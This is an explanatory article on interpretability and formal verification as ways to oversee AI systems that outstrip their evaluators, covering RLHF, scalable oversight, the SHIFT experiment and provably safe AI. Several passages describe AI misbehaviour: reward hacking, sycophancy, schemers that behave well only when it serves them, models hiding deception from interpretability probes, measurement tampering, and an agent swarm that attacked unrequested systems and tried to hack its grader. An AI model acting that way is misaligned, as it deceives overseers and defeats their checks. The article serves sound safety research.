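# Interpretability and formal verification as oversight of AI systems more capable than their evaluators

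## Why judging outputs may stop working, and what the two techniques are said to offer

AI oversight is the work of finding out whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend, and correcting it when it does not. Most oversight is output-based. Someone reads an answer, runs a piece of code or compares two summaries, and then judges the result. The evaluator is the person or team, perhaps with AI help, that decides whether the system is acting as it should. Output-based oversight works only if the evaluator is competent enough at the task to tell good outputs from bad ones. This condition is called evaluator superiority, although the evaluator need not be able to do the task, only to recognise when it has been done well.

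Many researchers expect that as AI systems improve, evaluators will no longer be able to judge their outputs reliably. Interpretability and formal verification might still work then. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and compute. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a stated requirement. Advocates argue that neither technique needs an evaluator as capable as the system. Critics answer that both still need one at some other step.

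### How human feedback trains a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts out as a predictor of text. Developers then usually shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out the usual order. Developers first fine-tune the model on instructions, to give it a sensible starting point. Next they show people a prompt with two of the model's answers and ask which is better, because people are more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. With these choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a single number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula connecting the numbers to the choices:

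P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for the prompt x. On the right, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If the reward for y₁ is higher by 2, it is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers with high rewards. This takes surprisingly little human effort. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, estimated that the human feedback for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came to about 50,000 comparisons.

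In this loop, people's choices are the only source of information about quality. If they prefer an answer that reads well but is wrong, the fitted reward is higher for that answer, and further training produces more like it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes several ways evaluation can go wrong. These include sycophancy, where the output plays to the evaluator's biases; reward hacking, where the system gets a good evaluation by cheating, for instance by bypassing the tests on its code; and cluelessness, where the evaluator has no idea what to think of the output.

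*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the formula fitted to evaluators' comparisons can rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose, with invented figures, that answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. A is long and technical, so people who compare it with either of the others are nearly guessing, and they pick it 51 times in 100. C is obviously broken, and B beats it 99 times in 100. Every majority is right, yet A wins 102 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 148. When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the formula ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first. The formula treats a lopsided vote as a sign of a large gap in quality, but here the vote mostly measured how easy the gap was to see.

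Hard comparisons become more common as systems improve. A graph in Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) shows the difficulty of the tasks AI systems can do rising with AI progress, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Leike expected RLHF to start failing once systems can do tasks too difficult for people to evaluate reliably.

Leike's proposed remedy was scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge outputs too hard for them to judge unaided, often with AI assistance. For example, a person reviewing a large code base will miss bugs, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input that breaks it, the person only has to confirm the bug. In an early experiment, AI-written critiques helped people find 50 per cent more flaws in summaries, though Leike conceded that the task was not hard for humans and the model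 was not superhuman. He pictured a ladder in which an assistant that people can check directly helps them check harder tasks, which yields a better assistant for the next rung. Further up, the assistant does work that nobody can check directly, and Leike said he did not know how one would establish when to trust it. Carlsmith doubts that this approach works for every task. He suggests that a giant team of average crowd workers could not evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and AI systems debated the considerations in front of them. String theorists might be in the same position when evaluating superhuman string theory.

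How close this is remains a matter of judgement. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025 that developers had not really met the problem yet, because they could still understand what current models did by reviewing it. Leike, by then also at Anthropic, agreed in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, describing this as doing alignment "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand the outputs. He also reported little progress on tasks that are both hard and fuzzy, although his team had focused its scalable-oversight research on them for a good part of 2025. Both assessments predate most of the models released in 2026.

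### Checking can be easier than finding

People can supervise others more skilled than themselves because judging an answer can take less skill than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can tell a good smartphone from a bad one without knowing how to build one. Leike's principle is that evaluation is easier than generation. Computer scientists have a formal version of it for NP, a large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems have no quick way to find a solution.

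A number makes the gap concrete. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n for which, he claimed, 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, and 67 was on it. In the nineteenth century Édouard Lucas announced that his calculations indicated otherwise. But Lucas's method, as Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, explained, can show that a number has factors without showing what they are. Frank Nelson Cole, an American mathematician, went looking for them. He sifted the first sixteen million numbers and got nothing. Then he tried to write 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a difference of two squares, narrowed down the candidates with a long series of divisibility conditions, and reached 381015982504² − 380822274783². Since x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), that gave him

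2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147573952589676412927 = 193707721 × 761838257287.

E. T. Bell later told a story in which Cole silently multiplied the factors out on a blackboard, and said afterwards that finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays". The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, distrusts the story and found no source for the quotation except Bell. The search was long in any case, but checking the result only requires multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one, which takes 108 single-digit products and a good deal of adding. A careful schoolchild could do it without knowing about quadratic remainders or having any reason to trust Cole. Lucas's evidence for the same fact is much harder to check, because the checker has to understand why the test works and then repeat the calculation.

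The multiplication proves that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but it does not prove that the two factors are prime. That would require more evidence.

Many tasks are harder to check than a factorisation but easier to check than a guess. Leike's favourite evidence is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and a dozen to review, and separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two committees choosing at random would already agree about 62 per cent of the time if the conference accepted a quarter of its submissions, and committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike also gives cases where checking work is not easier than producing it. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog and very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a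 dog. Deliberately hidden flaws are harder to find than honest mistakes, and reviewing a program for a hidden trap may be harder than rewriting it if the reviewer does not dare run it.

Other tasks have no easy final check like multiplication. Leike gave the example of economic policy, where he doubted that people have a good system for working out what good policy is. Carlsmith groups philosophy, forecasting the far future and designing overall strategies as conceptual research. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, without an experiment or formal method to settle who was right. He rates the human record at this as fairly weak. Much of research judgement belongs here too, since reviewers often disagree about whether a question was worth three years of work long after those years are over. With long-term advice, the outcome may also come too late to correct the adviser.

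Whether an advanced AI system is safe is itself a question of this sort. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that nobody can safely test such a system by putting it where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on models with deliberately planted faults, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. These pieces of evidence tend to share assumptions and methods, so they can all be wrong at once.

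### Judging the process instead of the product

When an output is too hard to judge, one can still ask how it was produced. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. A reader of a string theory textbook can evaluate the output by working through its claims, or the process by considering the professors' reputation and the peer review. Most real judgements mix the two, often without anyone noticing. A detective might believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob does not seem capable of inventing a story that good. The same alibi would be very weak evidence if Bob were a superintelligence, because he could easily have invented it.

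Interpretability is a way to evaluate the process that produces an output. In the extreme case Carlsmith describes, a tool is strong enough to reveal what an AI is trying to do, so someone who could not evaluate a piece of research would still have strong evidence that the system had tried to do it well. Anthropic describes the aim as checking whether a model reaches its outputs "for the right reason". The approach is also called cognition-based oversight. Hubinger argues for it on the grounds that a more capable model can be better at behaving well in tests, but is not clearly better at keeping the thought of the test out of its computation.

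Formal verification can apply to an AI system's outputs or to the process that produces them. If a system writes a program and a proof that the program is correct, the proof is evidence about an output. Carlsmith treats formal methods this way, as one reason mathematics is comparatively easy to evaluate. If the theorem is about the AI system itself, for example that a controller never issues a certain command whatever its input, the proof covers the process behind every output.

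### Networks, features and proofs

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes between an input and an output, so they change with each input. Developers can copy all of these numbers at any time, but they lack a way to work out what the numbers mean.

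A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that represents one concept or property. If a layer has a thousand activations, its state is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the point's position along one direction might correspond to how strongly the text concerns tax law. A single unit seldom corresponds to a single concept, because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, with overlapping representations.

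The sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling them apart. It is an auxiliary network that takes a list of activations h, turns it into a much longer list f with no negative entries, and then tries to rebuild h from f. In its basic form, training makes the following quantity small, where ĥ is the rebuilt list:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in f, so that only a few entries are above zero for any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then name each entry by looking at the inputs on which it is high. The name is a hypothesis, because nothing in the formula requires an entry to match a human concept.

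In formal verification, a specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. A specification for a program that sorts lists might require the output to be in ascending order for every input. This is inadequate, because a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times.

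A formal proof is a chain of steps from agreed axioms to a conclusion, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step. Because the rules are mechanical, checking a proof doesn't require understanding why the theorem holds, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run, relies on this kind of checking.

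### Three jobs

The claim that a technique "does not need an evaluator as capable as the system" is ambiguous, because oversight involves three separate jobs: producing evidence, checking it, and deciding what it must show before the system counts as acting well. A technique can do one of these jobs without such an evaluator and still depend entirely on one for another.

Finding Cole's factors took a gifted mathematician, but checking them took only arithmetic. The third job, deciding what counts as a correct answer, is easy to overlook because everyone already agreed on what it means for a number not to be prime. In RLHF, the system produces an answer, and one person decides with a single click both what a good answer would be and whether this is one. An evaluator who doesn't understand the subject well enough fails at both.

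Formal verification comes closest to Cole's case, because a small program could check a proof written by a system far beyond any human mathematician. The weak point is the specification. People can state what it means to sort a list, but nobody has a comparable definition of a business plan that leaves its customers better off, and someone who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one may not notice what a draft definition leaves out. A proof about actions in the physical world also needs a description of that world, and somebody has to judge whether the description is accurate.

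The first job looks the easiest with interpretability. Researchers can read activations without asking the system anything, which helps if its answers are unreliable, though Carlsmith allows that a sufficiently capable AI might manipulate its own internal states. Checking is harder than it is for proofs, because no program can confirm that an entry labelled "deception" tracks deception. Researchers have to test the label against cases where they already know the answer. The third job is to decide which internal concepts would be alarming, which requires understanding them. If a system has worked out something about the world that its overseers have never thought of, they may not know to look for it, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

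## The case for reading a model's internals

In 2019, Chris Olah expected more from interpretability than many AI safety researchers did. He led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger wrote that year after a long exchange with Olah, explains his reasons, though Hubinger warned that the text was his own reading of Olah's views. Olah compared the goal to running a compiler backwards. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions that people can't read, and researchers would turn a trained network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah thought this was possible because researchers kept finding meaningful features in networks, so with enough labour they could work through all of them. He did expect the concepts to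 become alien somewhere past human-level ability.

### What a readable network would be good for

Olah gave four uses for interpretability and put auditing first. Before release, developers would examine the network to find out what it had learned. If they found a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would discard the model and train another. His team measured its progress with a game. One researcher altered an image classifier, for example so that it labelled any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the classifier got wrong.

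Someone testing outputs would find that fault only by trying a picture with both animals in it, while someone reading the internals could in principle find it without such a picture and without being better than the classifier at anything. However, Hubinger added the condition that the system must not be trying to deceive the tools, which excludes the systems for which outside testing is weakest.

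Olah also hoped that understanding would change how people build networks. Developers mostly try techniques until a benchmark score goes up. If they knew why a model worked, they would also know more about where it would fail. He compared them to someone who has only ever seen people build bridges by piling up wood. That person would not know what to worry about in a longer bridge, but after seeing one proper structural analysis, they would notice when the next bridge lacked one. Olah accepted that better understanding could also speed up AI progress, but he bet that the good would outweigh the harm. He reasoned that if design based on understanding beats automated trial and error, progress speeds up but the field gets into the habit of understanding its systems. If it doesn't, little speeds up and auditing still works.

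With good enough interpretability tools, developers could also reward a model for how it reached an answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. This could train models to be right for the right reasons. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that a model trained to look good through a particular tool might fool the people who use that tool.

The most unusual proposal is the microscope, a network that developers would train to predict data and never let act. Researchers would examine its internals to find out what it had learned about the world, then decide for themselves what to do. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give linguists access to its knowledge of language instead of producing translations. Olah thought microscopes unlikely to compete with systems that act, and put most of his hopes elsewhere. Microscopes would also require the most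 from researchers, who would have to understand something that the network had worked out and people hadn't.

### Keeping the scan out of training

Testing from outside is especially weak at detecting deceit. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared it to asking people whether they are terrorists. The questioner may learn something from how they answer, but nobody would rely on it. With ordinary software, an inspector can look for the line of code that causes a fault, because a programmer wrote it. Developers of AI systems set the conditions of training, and the mechanisms emerge from that process, so there is no such line to find.

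When Amodei wrote the essay, he thought nobody had solid evidence, outside artificial experiments, of a model deceiving people to gain power. Some readers found the theoretical arguments for the danger compelling and others found them laughable. He expected that a "smoking gun", if there was one, would most likely come from interpretability. But the incident that alarmed him before he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) came to light through behaviour. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. So outputs can still reveal a great deal, at least about systems that are bad at hiding what they do, and the argument for looking inside is about systems that hide it well.

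Amodei wants developers to scan models the way doctors scan patients, before and after treatment. They would look for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that let users get around the model's safeguards, then retrain the model and scan it again. He compares RLHF and similar methods to a training set and interpretability to a test set, a batch of examples that researchers never train on.

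This complicates Olah's idea of rewarding the computation. Suppose developers have a feature they believe tracks deception, and they train the model to keep that feature's activation low. The model could stop deceiving, or it could keep deceiving and represent the deception in a way the feature doesn't pick up. Either would satisfy the training, and the tool would give the same reading afterwards. For this reason, Amodei would be very hesitant to train a production model directly on what the tools find.

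He also advises against using the scan too often to guide changes during one training run, because this can select for models that the scan wrongly clears. Suppose, for illustration, that a scan wrongly clears a faulty model 5 times in 100. A developer who scans one faulty model will probably catch it. But if the scan's error rate stays the same and its errors are independent, a developer who makes twenty faulty models, scans each and releases the first to pass has about a 64 per cent chance of finding one that passes.

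Amodei acknowledged that the tools had far to go. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion concepts. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They had also traced a few circuits, or chains of features. In one, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability reached that point. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

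In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun to use interpretability in audits of new models before release, looking for deception, scheming, power-seeking and any tendency to behave differently under evaluation. By *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he was asking for time as well as better tools. He wrote that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

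### Two models with the same outputs

In 2024 Samuel Marks, then a researcher at Northeastern University, gave a more exact argument for reading a model's internals. Training finds the models that score best, but developers can't conclude from this that the models are good. The score mostly reflects the approval of human evaluators, which a sycophantic model can also win. Marks put the chance of existential catastrophe from such models at 5 to 10 per cent. A schemer, which behaves well only as long as that serves some other aim, can also score well.

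The usual response is to get two models to produce different outputs and then help people judge which is better, for instance by having the models debate. Marks asked what an evaluator could do if this failed completely and no output distinguished a good model from a bad one. The evaluator could then only ask which model performs the intended computation, an approach he called cognition-based oversight. This argument by elimination shows that the evidence would have to come from the models' internals, but not whether anyone can read it there.

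Reading a model's internals also covers more than scalable oversight usually does. A model may act well in every case anyone examines but badly in a rare case nobody has tried, and judging the examined actions better won't reveal that.

"Any output an evaluator can judge" is hard to pin down for a chatbot, so Marks moved to classifiers, which give each input a label. His problem of discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers starts with a set of cases Dₐ, the ambiguous cases, inside a wider range D of cases on which people will use the classifier. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ give the same label on all the ambiguous ones:

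C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in Dₐ

Only one of them arrives at its labels in the intended way. The overseer has to say which is more accurate on D as a whole. The overseer may inspect the classifiers' activations on cases from Dₐ and may use ordinary unlabelled data, such as the underlying model's training text. The overseer may not see the correct label for any case where the classifiers disagree, because that would reveal which classifier is more accurate.

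Suppose a classifier must tell professors from nurses by their biographies, and in the dataset Dₐ all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. A classifier that uses profession and one that uses gender would agree on every biography in Dₐ. In the hard form of the problem, the overseer has no biographies of male nurses or female professors. In the relaxed form, the overseer has such biographies and can see that the classifiers disagree about them, but isn't told which label is right. Marks preferred progress on the hard form because he doubted that developers would always have many examples of the disputed cases.

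### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), on the professor-and-nurse problem. They used Pythia-70M, a language model with only about 70 million weights, and took the biographies from an existing dataset that records both profession and gender.

They first trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, using only male professors and female nurses. Then they tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Its labels matched the person's gender 87 per cent of the time and the profession only 62 per cent. These two figures are enough to work out what it was doing. Call its accuracy at profession p on the half of the balanced set where gender and profession go together as in training,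 and q on the other half:

(p + q) / 2 = 61.9 and (p + 100 − q) / 2 = 87.4

This gives p = 99.3 and q = 24.5. The classifier relied on gender about three-quarters of the time when classifying biographies of male nurses and female professors.

The next steps used no balanced data. Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the parts of each layer, which gave them a list of features 64 times as long as the list of activations it replaced. To find the features that mattered, they asked how much worse the classifier would do with each one off:

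effect of feature a = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x), where m(x) = −log C(y | x)

Here C(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to y, the label in the training data. If that probability is 0.9 with the feature and 0.6 without it, m rises from 0.11 to 0.51 when the feature is removed, so the effect is about 0.4. Rerunning the network for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how fast m changes as a feature changes. They took gradients at ten points between the feature's normal value and zero.

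That left 67 influential features. The researchers inspected each by hand, looking at the passages of general web text on which it was most active and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. Finally, they retrained the last layer on the original biographies of male professors and female nurses to recover some of the lost accuracy.

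The results on the balanced set are below, in per cent. A classifier that uses only profession should score about 50 on gender, because half of the people in each profession are women. The last column gives accuracy on the worst of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons neutralised, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
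| 55 features off, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features off, chosen by reading them | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, with the last layer retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on the balanced set from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing features by reading them worked as well as choosing them with the labels that SHIFT isn't allowed to see, and better for the worst-performing group. After retraining, the classifier matched one trained on the right answers from the start. Retraining on the old data didn't bring the gender signal back, presumably because most of the features that carried it were still off. The procedure depended on using features, since when the researchers tried it on single neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

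No labels on disputed cases were needed, because the people reading the features supplied the missing information. Gender and profession both predict the label perfectly in the training data, so the statistics give no reason to prefer either. But someone who knows that the task is to identify professions also knows that a feature for female pronouns is irrelevant. Marks and colleagues argue that such a signal is a problem because it is unintended, however well it predicts the label.

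A critic suggested to Marks that the general web text used to interpret the features had helped the experiment, since it surely contains male nurses and female professors. That would make the test closer to the relaxed form than the hard one. Marks answered that the biographies in the training set would have worked almost as well, because a feature that is high only on female pronouns is easy to recognise there. The researchers could not strictly rule out a feature that tracks female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but he thought that hypothesis was crazy. He acknowledged that similar hypotheses might be harder to dismiss for larger models and subtler behaviour.

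The people who judged the features had also designed the test, so they knew that gender was the planted fault. They would have recognised it anyway, but a real overseer would have to notice something unexpected. The autoencoders left 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, and any signal in that part would have remained. More fundamentally, SHIFT changes what the evaluator must judge, from whether a biography belongs to a nurse to whether a concept is relevant to nursing. That is easy for gender, but Marks doubted that anyone could tell a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans".

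This 2024 result comes from one dataset and a tiny model, so it is weak evidence about systems that people can't supervise. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates SHIFT with the same kind of example, a model that uses gender to tell doctors from nurses. The method is most likely to work where the wrong computation would look plainly suspicious even to someone who can't judge the answers.

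Marks's candidate for such a case was measurement tampering, in which a system gets good readings by interfering with the instruments. In his example, cameras watch a vault. One classifier reports whether the contents are safe, and another reports whether the cameras show them as safe. The two agree until somebody tampers with the cameras. Marks argued that the second classifier's output would depend on the cameras whatever the input, so interpretability tools ought to be able to identify it. The two are harder to tell apart if the first classifier also gets most of its information through the cameras. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had built a tampering benchmark that fits the relaxed form of the problem, with trusted cases where the readings are accurate and unlabelled cases where they may not be. Marks wrote that if interpretability couldn't do well on this benchmark, he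 would worry about its usefulness anywhere else.

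## The case for machine-checked proofs

Removing gender from the classifier worked because people could tell a relevant concept from an irrelevant one. Advocates of formal verification want to rely less on human judgement. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest version of their argument in *Provably safe systems*. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do something that is provably impossible. People could therefore use a proof even from a hostile system, as long as they had a reliable way to check it.

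### Why proofs are easy to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Even with only two symbols, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, which is more than a trillion at length 40. Finding a proof means searching that space, while checking one means going through a single string. MetaMath, a system for writing formal proofs, has a verifier of about 300 lines of Python, which a programmer could read in an afternoon. It can check any proof from ZFC, a set of axioms that can express all of mainstream mathematics, and the time it takes is proportional to the proof's length.

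Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over the search for proofs. AI systems had already learned to search enormous spaces of moves in chess and Go, and language models could help by breaking a proof into shorter lemmas. If a 40-bit proof splits into two 20-bit lemmas, a blind search covers 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ strings, or about two million, instead of about a trillion.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claimed that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems at least as capable as people. They started from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argued that since a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a powerful enough system may find it.

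However, a proof can exist without anyone having it. If a machine has finitely many states and a safety property holds in all of them, then checking the states one by one proves the property, but that proof may be too long for any computer to store. So a system that nobody has proved safe might still be safe, and a capable attacker might find nothing to exploit. Their more modest claim holds up better. Without a proof, people have to rely on evidence, which a capable adversary may be able to manufacture.

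### Programs that carry their own proofs

Proof-carrying code goes back to a 1998 thesis by the computer scientist George Necula. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it meets a stated requirement, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The early applications were narrow, such as proofs that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend the idea to anything a powerful AI system might run. They divided the work into four steps:

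1. Discover the algorithm and the knowledge the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write a program that meets it.
4. Prove that the program meets it.

One of the tasks collected by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, is small enough to follow through these steps. The task is to add two numbers in binary, where each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first. The specification first defines the value of a list:

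value(empty list) = 0, and value(x followed by rest) = x + 2 × value(rest)

It then requires that, for any lists a and b of 0s and 1s, add(a, b) contains only 0s and 1s and

value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)

The list [1, 1] has the value 3 and [1] has the value 1, so [0, 0, 1], which has the value 4, is a correct sum. The list [4] also has the value 4, but it fails because 4 is not a binary digit. The specification has no rules for carrying digits, which is left to whoever writes the program. The proof has to cover every pair of lists, including pairs far too long to test.

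For a long time people did all four steps themselves, and verifying whole operating-system kernels took them enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro noted that machine learning was already better than people at the first step for many tasks, such as translation. They wanted AI to write the program and the proof as well. People would remain responsible for the specification, though they could use AI to help make it complete, and AI would never write the proof checker.

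They also wanted to build the check into hardware. A chip would run only programs with valid proofs, and a DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof that the order was safe. This would also guard against deliberate misuse, because someone who downloaded a powerful model could not make the hardware run it in a way that broke the rules. But every maker of powerful chips would have to adopt the same standard, and someone would have to write specifications for all those machines.

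### Running programs instead of networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most powerful deployed systems would not be neural networks, a view they called controversial. Networks learn very well because developers can improve them through many small adjustments to their weights, which isn't possible with ordinary programs. After training, a network is only one of several efficient ways to carry out a large calculation. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed using networks to discover algorithms, then transferring those algorithms to ordinary programs that people or machines can verify. They predicted that this would not reduce performance.

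A network could itself write down what it knows, as a scientist turns a feel for moving objects into equations. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that this might require intelligence at least as general as a human's, in which case the method would become available only after the dangerous systems existed. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the network's internals and extract the algorithm. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a toy case of this approach, in which he and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then produced a Python program from the network, and they proved in Dafny, a language for verified programming, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data.

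Interpretability is less demanding here than in the gender experiment because nobody needs to trust the extraction tool's reading of the network. The proof is about the resulting program, so if the tool misreads the network, either the proof will fail or the program will meet the specification anyway.

Addition is a favourable case because its specification fits on one line. The best translation systems are networks because nobody managed to write down the rules of translation, and nobody has a formal definition of a good translation that a proof could use. Tegmark also suggested that most of the weights in a large language model store facts, and that developers could separate these from the smaller part that contains algorithms. A proof could cover the algorithms, but not facts such as Austin being the capital of Texas, which don't follow from mathematical axioms.

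Two years later, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) answered the worry about timing by conjecturing that the share of its knowledge a network can export grows with its intelligence. Tegmark's illustration was that cats can't write programs, people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and a system near superintelligence would be very good at it. He gave no experimental evidence. Even if he is right about the share, the amount of unexported knowledge could grow as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network knows 100 things and can export 10 of them, and that its successor knows 1,000 and can export 500. The share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but the knowledge that stays inside rises from 90 things to 500. That increase matters because companies deploy the networks themselves.

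### Guaranteed safe AI

A second proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, allows the AI system to remain a neural network. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or some other certificate that people can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

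For the binary adder, a specification that covers inputs and outputs is enough. A self-driving car outputs steering and braking commands, and the requirement is that nobody gets hurt. To get from one to the other, a verifier needs a description of the car, the road and how other drivers may behave. The guarantee then has this form, where A is the AI system, W the world model and S the specification:

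P(A violates S, if the world behaves as W describes) ≤ δ

In an ordinary formal proof, δ is zero. In other cases the verifier might establish that δ is below, say, one in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the guarantee can hold "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". The guarantee is about the consequences of the system's actions, not the reasons for them. Suppose a network nobody understands plans routes for a warehouse robot. A verifier checks each proposed route against a model of the warehouse, and the robot moves only if the route provably stays clear of people. The network might have a hidden aim, but it can only act through routes that pass the check. The verifier also doesn't need to know how developers trained the network.

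This works only if the world model covers every effect that matters to the specification, a condition Dalrymple and colleagues include in their definition. If the network could also send messages to the warehouse staff, a proof about routes would not limit what it wrote to them. People don't need to understand the AI system, but Dalrymple and colleagues say they must be able to trust the world model and should ideally be able to understand it.

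Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and count only the top three levels as strong. At level 8, the method includes a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour it has covered so far. At level 9, it gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct, relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the verifier's code.

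They also suggested that developers could get proofs safely by training an AI system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only by adding theorems to a library. The system would learn little about the outside world and have no way to influence it. Much of the later progress has come from general-purpose models instead.

### What AI systems can prove by late 2026

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, the best evidence that AI could write the proofs came from MetaMath. An OpenAI model proved 56.5 per cent of its theorems without help in 2020, and a Meta system reached 82.6 per cent in 2022. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score on a standard set of competition problems was 50 per cent in mid-2024, and that Seed-Prover, a specialised system, reached 99.6 per cent in 2025. Together with a geometry program, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at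 the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI moved from competition problems to research, publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an influential assumption about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

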